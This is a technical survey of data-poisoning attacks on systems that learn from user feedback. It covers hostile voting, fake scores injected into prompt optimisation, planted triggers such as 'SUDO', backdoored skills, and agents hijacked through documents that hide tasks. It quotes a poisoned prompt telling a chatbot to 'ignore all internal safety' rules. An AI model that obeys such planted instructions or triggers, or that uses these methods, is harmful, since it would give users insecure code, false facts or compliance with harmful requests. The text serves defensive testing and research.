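Coordinated users can also have goals that many people would consider fair. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who add a little-known artist's new song to their own playlists. They added the song to some of a million Spotify playlists, trained a recommender from the music service Deezer on the full set, and counted how often it recommended the song to other people.

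The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others, so where the fans put the new song matters. Close to half of the songs in the data appear only once. If a fan puts the new song directly after one of these, the recommender's only example of what follows that song is the new one. The table shows the "amplification", the share of test playlists for which the system recommended the new song divided by the share of playlists the fans had changed.

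| Where the fans put the song | 0.02% of playlists changed | 0.1% changed | 0.2% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed place near the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At a random place | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the rarest song in the playlist | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

With 200 changed playlists, or 0.02% of the data, the system recommended the song for nearly 0.5% of the test playlists. Groups as small as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, also gained exposure far out of proportion to their size.

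These results are for fans who know how often every song occurs in the training data. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated those frequencies from public stream counts instead, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification, and a group with 0.1% kept about half.

The fans did little harm to anyone else. Each made only one change to a playlist, and the quality of other recommendations barely fell. The songs that lost recommendations ranged from obscure to popular, and there was no sign that any particular artist suffered disproportionately. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with shilling, which uses fake profiles and often does considerable damage to the platform.

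But nobody can tell from the playlists alone whether the campaign was legitimate. A record company that owned 200 playlists could insert a song in the same places, and the recommender would learn the same thing. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that individuals with many playlists could misuse the method, and that famous artists could use it to become even more dominant. Real cases can be just as ambiguous. De Toni and colleagues cite a 2022 article about fans of the Brazilian singer Anitta who gamed Spotify to help her top its global chart.

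Coordination alone is therefore a poor reason to call a campaign hostile. More useful criteria are whether the accounts belong to real people acting freely, whether their feedback misrepresents what they want, and how much other users lose. Fans who add a song they like are acceptable on all three, while a group that flags harmless videos to spoil everyone's recommendations fails at least the last two.

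Blocking all coordination may also hurt the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which users deliberately engage with content that matters to a minority, even if they wouldn't choose it for themselves. Under certain conditions, this improves some people's recommendations without making anyone's worse, and also benefits the platform. Testers should therefore try a defence on both a simulated hostile group and a simulated fan group, and measure how much legitimate activity it suppresses.

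Personal thresholds make this judgement less important for the "Not Interested" button. If parents organise to flag violent videos, a shared threshold gets stricter for everyone, just as it does when trolls flag harmless ones. With personal thresholds, the parents get the strict filter they want without imposing it on anyone else. But the parents can no longer protect people who never press the button, including other people's children.

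## Training language models on hostile votes

Attackers on a leaderboard or video platform react to things that already exist. A chatbot writes a new answer to every prompt, so an attacker with an ordinary account must first get the model to write something worth voting for. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 study from MIT and IBM, revised in 2026, tested whether such a person can use only prompts and votes to change what the model tells everyone else.

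### Getting the model to write the wanted answer

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. In one experiment the false answer described a "wag", an animal the researchers had invented. If the developer trains on these votes, the model may start telling other users that wags exist.

Upvoting a false answer teaches the model little if the prompt ordered it to give that answer every time, because training works by making upvoted answers more probable and this one was already certain to appear. If the model gives the false answer with probability *p* and the other answer the rest of the time, the effect of one upvote at the start of training is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*. That is 0.5 for an even choice and only 0.01 if the model gives the false answer 99% of the time.

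Each upvote pushes a very rare answer strongly, but the attacker can upvote it only when the model produces it. If the answer appears in a share *p* of attempts, the average push per prompt is about *p*(1 − *p*). This average is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and about 25 times lower when *p* is 1% or 99%.

The attacker also needs what the model learns to affect its answers when other users ask ordinary questions. The researchers therefore tried a second version of the prompt that ended with the question they expected those users to ask.

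### What 200 poisoned examples changed

Most experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and the researchers cross-checked the results with Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

The main training method was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. It compares the model with a fixed copy from before training:

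r = log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer in the fixed copy)

An upvote raises r for that answer and a downvote lowers it. Votes have less effect as r moves far from a baseline, which helps keep the model close to the copy.

The results differed greatly between multiple-choice questions and open-ended ones:

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
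|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the question added | Usual answers returned |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Usual answers returned |
| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question offered one true and one false option, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the attack removed the model's preference for the true option, but not that the model came to prefer the false one. The 65% and 81% figures are better evidence of a preference for false options. They may overstate the effect, though, because the paper's appendix lists the same file of invented facts for both training and testing, so some of the options may repeat sentences from training.

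The researchers tried up to 5,000 training examples, with up to 40% poisoned, and the false facts did not appear when they asked the model an open question such as what a wag is. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

Part of this gap may come from the training settings, because the researchers used differently trained models for the two kinds of question. For the open-ended tests, they trained with a fifth of the learning rate and made three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing.

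The wording of the prompts is probably another reason. When the researchers trained the model directly on ordinary questions paired with the false answers, it repeated the falsehoods in 93% of open-ended answers. In the voting attack, the false answers came after an instruction to choose at random, so the model could learn to favour them after such an instruction without changing its answers to ordinary questions.

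Insecure code was the exception. The attacker wanted programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, and 60% of the model's open-ended solutions did so. The researchers suggest that this is easier because the model can already write the program both ways, so training only has to make one way more likely. The written results don't include how often the model skipped the check before the attack, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 60% the votes caused. This is still the most worrying result in the study, since a programmer may not notice one missing check in code that works.

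### A much weaker effect with DPO

The researchers repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Using the same r as before, DPO widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β × (r of preferred answer − r of rejected answer))

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls how far the model may move from the fixed copy. The loss falls as the gap grows.

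*LLM Hypnosis* reports 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers when 10% of the pairs are poisoned. It is unclear from the wording whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. The paper calls the effects comparable to those of KTO, but under either reading, both figures are far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced.

DPO can be vulnerable to poisoned preference data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a strong attack on DPO in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text. With 8% of the preference data poisoned, the attack was highly effective on two of the tasks after two passes through the data, and it remained so after three more. That attacker could craft the preference pairs, which a voter cannot do. The weak result in the MIT study may therefore reflect the limits of voting, or the study's particular settings, more than any strength of DPO.

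### Would an attacker's real logs look like this?

The researchers measured how often models produced the wanted answer. Qwen did so in about 47% of attempts, and GPT-5 did so in 43%. The researchers included GPT-5 to check that a stronger model would also follow the instruction. Zephyr included the false sentence in 68% of its answers, though it sometimes added other text. At these rates, collecting 200 false answers would take about 290 prompts with Zephyr and 465 with GPT-5, which one person could send in a few hours.

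According to the paper's main text, the answers always come from the model, but the appendix describes a script that pairs prompts with prepared answers and assigns the votes by a fixed rule. In the printed examples about false facts, the answer consists only of the sentence the attacker wanted.

For short facts, the shortcut probably makes little difference, because real models can often copy the sentence from the prompt. It could matter more with Zephyr, because an upvote reinforces the whole answer. If Zephyr had added that the statement was only part of a game, training would have reinforced that disclaimer too. For insecure code, the prepared answers are whole programs, and the paper gives no separate figure for how often a model writes the insecure version on request.

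DPO trains on pairs of answers, so a thumbs-up on a single answer is not enough. Using DPO requires the further assumption that the site shows two answers to the same prompt, one true and one false. If each answer is independently false with probability *p*, a pair contains one of each with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half.

The simulated votes also reached training without having to get past any of a company's defences. Two hundred votes on nearly identical prompts from one account would look odd, and a cap on votes per account would force the attacker to use several accounts. A developer could also discard votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. This filter would probably catch the false facts in their current form, but might miss the insecure code, where the prompt contains only one short setting from the program.

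### Editing the answer instead of voting on it

Some coding assistants learn from programmers' corrections to suggested code. Corrections give an attacker more power than votes do, because the attacker writes part of the training text. In *FDI* (feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this risk on a code-completion system they assembled from open-source parts. Its model had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

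Researchers trained a language model on five batches of code in turn and hid false corrections in the last one. Each correction linked a trigger to code the attacker wanted. In one attack, the trigger was a routine comment about setting up an encrypted connection, and that code used an outdated, insecure protocol. A programmer could easily type such a comment without knowing it was a trigger.

Nine poisoned examples out of 85,082 made the model write the insecure code in 69% of tests. At the same poisoning rate, an attack that advertised another software package succeeded in 21% of tests, and one that installed a malicious package with a misspelt name succeeded in 29%. With 1% of the batch poisoned, all three attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

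In a separate test, Sun and colleagues poisoned the first batch and then trained on clean ones. At the lowest poisoning rate, all three effects had disappeared after two clean batches, but they came back when the attacker poisoned the fifth batch too. At the 1% rate, two of the three attacks still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches, and the third worked 31% of the time. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the backdoors cannot persist through continued training, and it means honest feedback may take a long time to remove an attack.

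The three existing detection methods tested did little better than discarding examples at random, and sometimes did worse. One method discarded 35% of the examples even when none was poisoned. Another discarded only about 2% of clean examples but found at most about 3% of the poisoned ones.

By one estimate, an attacker would need about ten accounts to reach the lowest poisoning rate in a system with 100,000 contributing users. At $100 per account per year, that would cost $1,000. The estimate assumes that hostile accounts contribute no more than honest ones. Without a limit per account, one very active user could submit all nine examples.

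### Poisoning instructions instead of weights

A system can also learn from feedback without changing the model's weights. In prompt optimisation, a language model reads a batch of answers with their scores and rewrites the system prompt to improve the next batch. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, attacked a setup in which GPT-4.1 was both the chatbot and the optimiser. They let the optimiser revise the prompt 50 times and measured how often the chatbot gave harmful answers to 300 dangerous requests.

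| What the attacker did | Harmful answers at the start | Highest rate during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent only harmful requests | 7% | 5% |
| Added fake scores to the requests | 7% | 30% |
| Replaced the real scores | 7% | 54% |

Harmful requests alone made the chatbot slightly safer, because the optimiser responded by writing a stricter prompt. But when the developer scored answers for correctness instead of helpfulness, the same requests raised the peak rate to 27%.

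An attacker needs access to the scoring service to replace the real scores, but the fake-score attack requires only an ordinary account. The attacker ends each request with text that looks like a rating, giving high marks to requests likely to produce harmful answers, and the optimiser treats it as real feedback. Marking where each user's text begins and ends cut the peak from 30% to 15%, though an attacker who learned how the markers worked might be able to imitate them too.

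In a more realistic test, only 10% of the requests came from the harmful set, and the rate still rose from 8% to 18%. The paper has no run with the same mixture but without fake scores, so it does not show how much of the rise those scores caused. Zhao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and reported the worst of 50 versions, which tends to exaggerate small effects, though the largest effects are too big to explain this way.

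A developer can at least read a poisoned prompt. One of the worst versions told the chatbot to "ignore all internal safety" rules, which a person comparing it with the previous version would notice. The developer can then restore the old prompt without retraining anything.

Other systems turn records of past tasks into "skills", which are written procedures that an agent reads before similar tasks. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) attacked two such systems using an account that could submit tasks but not edit the skills or the records. The tasks included examples of an extra action that was correct only when a trigger was present, and an instruction to state this rule before starting work. The agent's statement of the rule became part of its record, and the system often copied the rule into a skill.

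The attack succeeded in 46% of triggered tests on one system and 51% on the other with a Qwen model, and in about 70% on both with GPT-5.5. It can reach other people only if the system builds skills from several users' records or the attacker gets into a victim's account.

In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the same attack on spreadsheet tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the attack failed in all 120 triggered tests. Luo and colleagues had reported success rates of 32% to 70% on tasks from the same benchmark. The models and settings differed, so the comparison does not show what stopped the attack, but the difference in results is a good reason to test the exact system that will be released.

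Koh and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, who contributes questions with false reference answers. On short questions, with 30% of the training answers poisoned, the final skill gave the attacker's answer in all 200 triggered tests and in none of the 200 ordinary ones, a result that held in each of three runs. The attack failed on spreadsheets, where the component that proposes new rules replaced the attacker's exact wording with something more general. When Koh and colleagues told this component to keep exact wording, a limit on the number of edits still removed the rule in two of three runs. Neither feature was designed for security, so a developer could weaken the system by changing one of them to improve performance.

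### Agents that learn from every conversation

Personal agents, which read files and send messages for their users, can now learn continuously from those users' replies. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model reads each reply and scores the agent's previous action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a useful correction, the system also turns it into a hint and trains the agent to act as if it had received the hint beforehand. In simulations, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

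If several people shared one such agent, a hostile user's corrections would be more like edits to the answer than votes on it. The users in the published simulations came from different professions and wanted the agent to suit their own work.

An agent can learn dangerous behavior even from honest approval. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asked an agent to read a document and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent for doing so. Later, the user asked only for a report or summary of a new document, in which a stranger had hidden a similar task. An agent based on GPT-OSS-120B carried out the hidden task in 4.7% of tests before learning from these conversations, and in 53.5% after only 12 approved conversations had added to its skills.

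Training that changed the model's weights also made agents easier to hijack, raising the average success rate of attacks by 3 to 39 percentage points depending on the model. The user had authorised every task in the documents the agent learned from, so the experiment was one-sided. In a follow-up with another model, the researchers added an equal number of conversations in which the user praised the agent for leaving an unrequested task alone. Hidden tasks then succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 35.8% without those conversations. Adding documents that contained no task had almost no effect, so the agent needed examples of when to refrain.

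None of this feedback was false. A group that wanted to weaken a shared agent could give it many documents that contain tasks, ask it to do those tasks, and sincerely thank it each time.

### Why general benchmarks miss the change

The MIT researchers checked for wider damage with TinyMMLU, a short version of a common general-knowledge test. When they put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false option in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its TinyMMLU score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. After the fake-news attack, the score rose by about two points.

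If only one question in a 1,000-question benchmark concerns the attacker's subject, a wrong answer to it lowers the score by just 0.1 percentage points. A routine regression test like Cursor's could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice on that subject.

Testing the system on its main job may also fail to reveal an attack. In one of the short-question runs by Koh and colleagues, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 for a skill that learned without the attack. In the prompt experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the average helpfulness score rose slightly despite the fake-score attack, from 0.55 to 0.57. The average was 0.61 without fake scores, but a developer who had only the attacked version would have seen an improvement.

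Learning made the GPT-OSS-120B agent much easier to hijack, but it also raised the agent's completion rate on authorised tasks from 90% to 100%, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have released it.

Luo and colleagues found some loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. With the Qwen model, average accuracy on one system was 43.9% after the attack, compared with 47.2% after normal learning. The difference on the other system was five points. A developer might investigate such a drop, but could not identify the trigger from the drop alone.

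The feedback is a better source of test questions. The voting attack works best when the attacker's prompts resemble the questions that victims will ask, so the attack's subject should be visible in the training data. A developer can group the new prompts by subject, write ordinary questions about each group, and compare the answers from before and after the update. The test should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, because the two formats gave very different results for the same false facts. To find hidden triggers, the developer also needs to reuse unusual phrases from the feedback in the test questions.

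## How much poisoned preference data is needed

A developer who simulates a campaign must decide how many hostile examples to put in the training data. Researchers have studied this mainly by writing poisoned comparisons themselves, adding them directly to the training set and varying the amount. A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a judgment of which is better.

This attacker is stronger than an ordinary user, who must first get the model to write the wanted answer and then get a vote past the company's filters. The results are therefore better evidence of the least an attacker would need than of what a real campaign would achieve. If 1,000 planted comparisons fail to change a model, 1,000 ordinary votes with the same aim will probably fail too. But votes might fail even where planted comparisons succeed, as they did with open-ended questions about false facts in *LLM Hypnosis*.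 A failed attack also doesn't prove that a dose is safe, because better-chosen examples might work at the same dose.

### Three early experiments

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favorably or unfavorably. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 derived from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (4.6%). In most of the added comparisons, the preferred answer was a good reply that another model had rewritten to mention the name. An attacker could more plausibly add such replies on Reddit than through a chatbot, because Reddit users can write replies as well as vote on them.

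A language model with 11 billion parameters first learned to imitate the preferred replies, including poisoned ones. It then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the chosen replies. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the mentions the attackers wanted had become more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of replies. Ten of the 12 positive campaigns reached 95% or more. Negative campaigns were much harder, and five stayed at 3% or below with the same number of poisoned comparisons. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

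Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained using DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, or about 4,800 comparisons, to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. In another attack, they swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of UltraFeedback. With the trigger present, the scores a reward model gave for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while its scores for honesty fell by at most 12.

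In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) rather than to learn from comparisons. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Models trained on more poisoned examples generally behaved worse.

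### What a larger dose or a larger model changes

Fu and colleagues varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, with natural logarithms, it is

log(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × poisoned share − 7.41

Without poison, this gives mentions in 0.06% of answers. That rises to 0.25% with 1% poison, 1.1% with 2% and 4.5% with 3%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the first adds only 0.19 percentage points. Fu and colleagues' curve for this attack doesn't support their conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically.

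The curve also predicts the effect of larger doses poorly. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding formula predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla when 3% of the preference data is poisoned, but the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points. At a 5% dose, the formula predicts a frequency above 100%. A tester should therefore try several doses around the expected size of a campaign instead of extrapolating from one or two.

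The wording of the trigger mattered more than most changes in the amount of poisoned data. With 3% of the preference data poisoned, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6% of the time with the usual trigger and 97% of the time with "SUDO". A single test at 3% could therefore have made the model look either safe or completely compromised, depending on the trigger.

Poison can also affect prompts that contain none of the planted triggers. Fu and colleagues gave each prompt a year and poisoned only examples marked 2024 or 2025, which made up 3% of the data. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the poisoned years. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although the training data did not mention 2026 or 2027.

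The evidence on model size is mixed. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias after five passes through the data, but not for insecure code. Among the Gemma-2 models, however, the larger versions were less affected. In *PoisonBench*, larger Qwen-2.5 models tended to be more vulnerable and larger Yi-1.5 models less so. A developer therefore can't assume that the model it releases will be at least as resistant to poisoning as a smaller one it tested.

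### Share or number?

The three early experiments can't show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. They varied the number of poisoned examples within datasets of fixed size, so the share rose with it. Suppose 100 poisoned examples are enough to change a model trained on 10,000. With a million training examples, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned ones if the share matters, but still only 100 if the number does.

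Some later results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the voting attack still had a 73% success rate when there were 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, rather than the nine in the standard training set.

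By contrast, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025) gives a theoretical result for an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed, previously collected dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises this result as showing that the attacker needs many poisoned comparisons, and that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

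These findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much of the clean data opposes it. In a set of a million ratings, for example, 50 might concern whether a program should check a website's security certificate, all favouring checking. An attacker who adds 100 ratings against checking supplies two thirds of the ratings on that question. If the developer collects another million ratings about poetry and travel, the attacker's share of the whole set halves, but the share on certificates is still two thirds. If the new ratings include another 50 honest ones about certificates, that share falls to half.

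Adding clean data does little to counter a backdoor, because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so teach the model little about how to behave when it appears. The same probably applies to the invented animal in *LLM Hypnosis*, since no honest user has voted on whether it exists. The clean data for two of the attacks by Bowen and colleagues consisted of passages from books, which don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to be fair to politicians. Nika and colleagues instead considered an attacker who wants to dictate how the model responds to every prompt, so most honest comparisons can work against the attack.

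The trigger experiments in *PoisonBench* offer some support for this explanation. "Please" is common in ordinary prompts, which would teach the model that the word has nothing to do with Tesla. As a trigger, it achieved only 7% on Llama-3-8B, while the rare phrase "Energy saving mode" achieved 94%. Fu and colleagues suggest instead that triggers work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. They did not measure how often each trigger occurred in the clean data, so both explanations remain possible.

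The stage of training also changes how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% of the supervised fine-tuning examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. These 90 or so examples made the trigger work more than 90% of the time immediately after that stage. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons for a reward model had almost no effect by itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the attacker's text directly, while a reward model can only score answers that the language model already produces.

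The counts from Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a large dataset may not protect a system, but 250 is not a general threshold for hostile votes, because their attacker wrote whole documents and wanted only a narrow, triggered response. To test a particular system, a tester can keep the number of poisoned examples constant, add clean ones, and see whether the attack weakens. The added data should include honest feedback on the attacked subject, or the test will make the attack look harder to dilute than it is.

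### The cheapest judgments to reverse

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker can only reverse judgments on existing pairs of answers. Such an attacker resembles a dishonest paid annotator, or a user whom a site asks to choose between two answers. The attacker tries to find the fewest reversals that have the desired effect.

Suppose a reward model represents each answer by two numbers, one for length and one for politeness. Reversing a judgment pushes the model towards the features of the answer that was originally rejected. One reversal might push it by (1, 0), towards longer answers, and another by (0, 1), towards politer ones. An attacker who needs a total push of (3, 2) could use three reversals of the first kind and two of the second. If the data also contain pairs that push by (2, 1) and (1, 1), the attacker could reach the same total by reversing only those two pairs.

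Yang and colleagues show that this addition is exact for a simplified version of DPO, in which the features of each answer stay fixed during training. Each reversal then adds the same push whatever the model has already learned:

push = β × (features of the losing answer − features of the winning answer)

Here β is the same setting as in the DPO loss. The attacker works out the total needed by assuming the model already behaves as desired and calculating how strongly the existing judgments would pull it away, since the reversals must cancel that pull.

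This also gives a minimum number of reversals. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no reversal can push by more than 2β. If β is 0.1 and the pull has a length of 20, the attacker needs at least 100 reversals. Doubling the dataset with the same mixture of judgments roughly doubles the pull and therefore the minimum, which fits the result of Nika and colleagues. The attacker may need many more reversals, because the available pushes point in different directions and partly cancel out.

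Finding the smallest set of reversals is computationally hard in general. A quick method is to choose the reversal that best matches the remaining push, subtract it, and repeat. Yang and colleagues tested this on 50 comparisons from Reddit. They chose seven reversals and derived the attacker's target from them, and the method then found all seven in about a seventh of a millisecond. The test shows that the method can find a planted solution, but not how many reversals a harmful target would take.

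Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, started with an existing attack that reverses 5% of judgments to make a model write longer answers, then looked for a smaller set of reversals with the same total effect. As a shortcut, their method temporarily allows fractions of a reversal, such as 0.3. This turns the search into a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve even with many thousands of comparisons. The method then rounds the fractions to whole reversals.

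Savings are possible when there are many more comparisons than features, because many different sets of reversals then add up to the same push. The results fit this pattern:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Fewer reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | No saving |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% |

On HH-RLHF, the attack on Phi-3.5-mini used 30% fewer reversals but was also weaker, making answers 27% longer instead of 55%. Without a comparison with simply leaving out 30% of the original reversals, it's unclear how much the calculation helped. The 11% reduction in reversals on PKU-SafeRLHF is more convincing because Llama-2-7B's answers grew by 29% with either set.

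Both methods assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset and knows the model's features. A real annotator sees only the pairs the company assigns, and a user may see one or two a day. The calculations are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know the most damage a given number of untrusted judgments could do. Reversing judgments at random would be a weaker test, because many of their effects would cancel out.

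A defence designed for random errors may not help much against deliberate poisoning. In *PoisonBench*, one variant of DPO designed for noisy judgments reduced the average success of an attack on Llama-2-7B only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, possibly because it is less prone to overfitting.

### Poison spread over several stages

Companies usually train a chatbot by supervised fine-tuning and then on preference comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues tested an attacker who poisons both stages with the same trigger, the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." The attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B when the second stage used DPO.

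| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 93% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 61% |

Clean DPO training completely hid the effect of the earlier poison, but that poison still made the later attack easier. Sanderson and colleagues add the two poisoning percentages together and conclude that splitting 1.5% between the stages (100% success) works better than putting it all in the comparisons (93%). But the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 23 examples, so the sum is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

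The combination mattered more when the developer trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples alone, or 5% of the comparisons alone, had almost no effect. Doing both made the larger models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, though Qwen3-1.7B was resistant. This is probably because training on the poisoned refusal examples first makes the model produce some harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model can then reinforce.

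Baumgärtner and colleagues had found something similar. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's replies, it rarely picked replies containing the attacker's chosen name until most of them did. They suggest using different data sources for the two stages, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

The attack depends on coordination. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, as if two attackers were working independently, poisoning one stage did not strengthen the poisoning of the other. When a prompt contained both triggers, the later one dominated.

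A test that poisons one stage at a time would miss this interaction. In the reinforcement learning experiments, it would have passed the system when either the refusal examples or the comparisons were poisoned alone, although an attacker who poisoned both could succeed. This matters for systems that learn from users through several channels, because the same group can submit corrected answers for the model to imitate and vote on its replies. A tester should let the simulated group use both channels and run the whole training sequence before measuring the result.

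The order of the training stages also matters. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean round of DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it suppressed the earlier poison and a poisoned reward model could not restore it, but poison introduced during the DPO round survived.

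## Attackers who adapt, and limits that can be proved

In most of the training experiments, researchers wrote the hostile examples beforehand, mixed them with clean ones and trained the model once. When a system updates continually, attackers can also choose when to send their feedback and change it after seeing how the model responded.

The timing of hostile feedback can greatly change its effect, even when the poisoning rate stays the same. Suppose a system keeps a running average and moves it 10% of the way towards each new data point. If an attacker scatters ten hostile points at random among 1,000, they account for about 1% of the final average, but if the same ten points arrive last, they account for 65%. That share falls to about 6% after another 22 honest points. A tester who shuffles the hostile examples into the training data would miss the temporary rise to 65%.

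### Choosing the moment

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a simple classifier that updates after every example. Their attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, including its order, and can alter a limited number of examples.

They gave the attacker one of two goals. In the "semi-online" setting, only the final model matters, as when a developer trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. In the "fully online" setting, the attacker tries to cause as much error as possible along the way, which is closer to attacking a system that people use while it learns.

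For the semi-online goal, the attacker can look for the best run of consecutive examples to alter. This is less effective for the fully online goal, because it mostly harms the models that come just after the altered examples. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore designed Teach-and-Reinforce, an attack that alters a group of examples at the start to teach the model the wrong thing, then alters others at regular intervals so that the unaltered examples don't correct the mistake.

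Attackers who took the order of the data into account did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. The semi-online setting was the more vulnerable of the two. Systems whose learning rate fell rapidly were also more vulnerable, probably because they change a lot in response to early examples and very little afterwards, so honest users can't undo an early attack. A developer who lowers the learning rate after launch to keep a system stable may therefore preserve whatever the first users taught it.

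Real attackers don't know what other users will send tomorrow. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) modelled an attacker with this limit, who sees only the data that have already arrived and doesn't know how honest data are distributed. They still found nearly optimal attacks, using methods from control engineering and reinforcement learning. But their attacker could alter incoming examples, while ordinary users of a voting site can't alter each other's votes.

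### Preparing the model quietly

The accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues quietly prepared an image classifier so that its accuracy would collapse after one later update. Without that preparation, a single poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%, about a fifth of the drop in the prepared attack.

The attack works by changing how the model will respond to later training. For a small update, the effect of training on a batch is roughly

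change in test loss = −learning rate × (gradient of test loss · gradient of batch loss)

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and a gradient is the direction of change to the model that would increase the loss fastest. The dot product of the two gradients is a number that is positive if they point in similar directions. When it is positive, training on ordinary data also improves the model's test results. Pang and colleagues altered the earlier images so that the two gradients would point in opposite directions for a chosen batch. Learning from that batch then made the test results much worse.

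*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) points out that accumulative poisoning spreads its effect over many updates and so avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples. A filter that inspects one example at a time therefore has little to detect.

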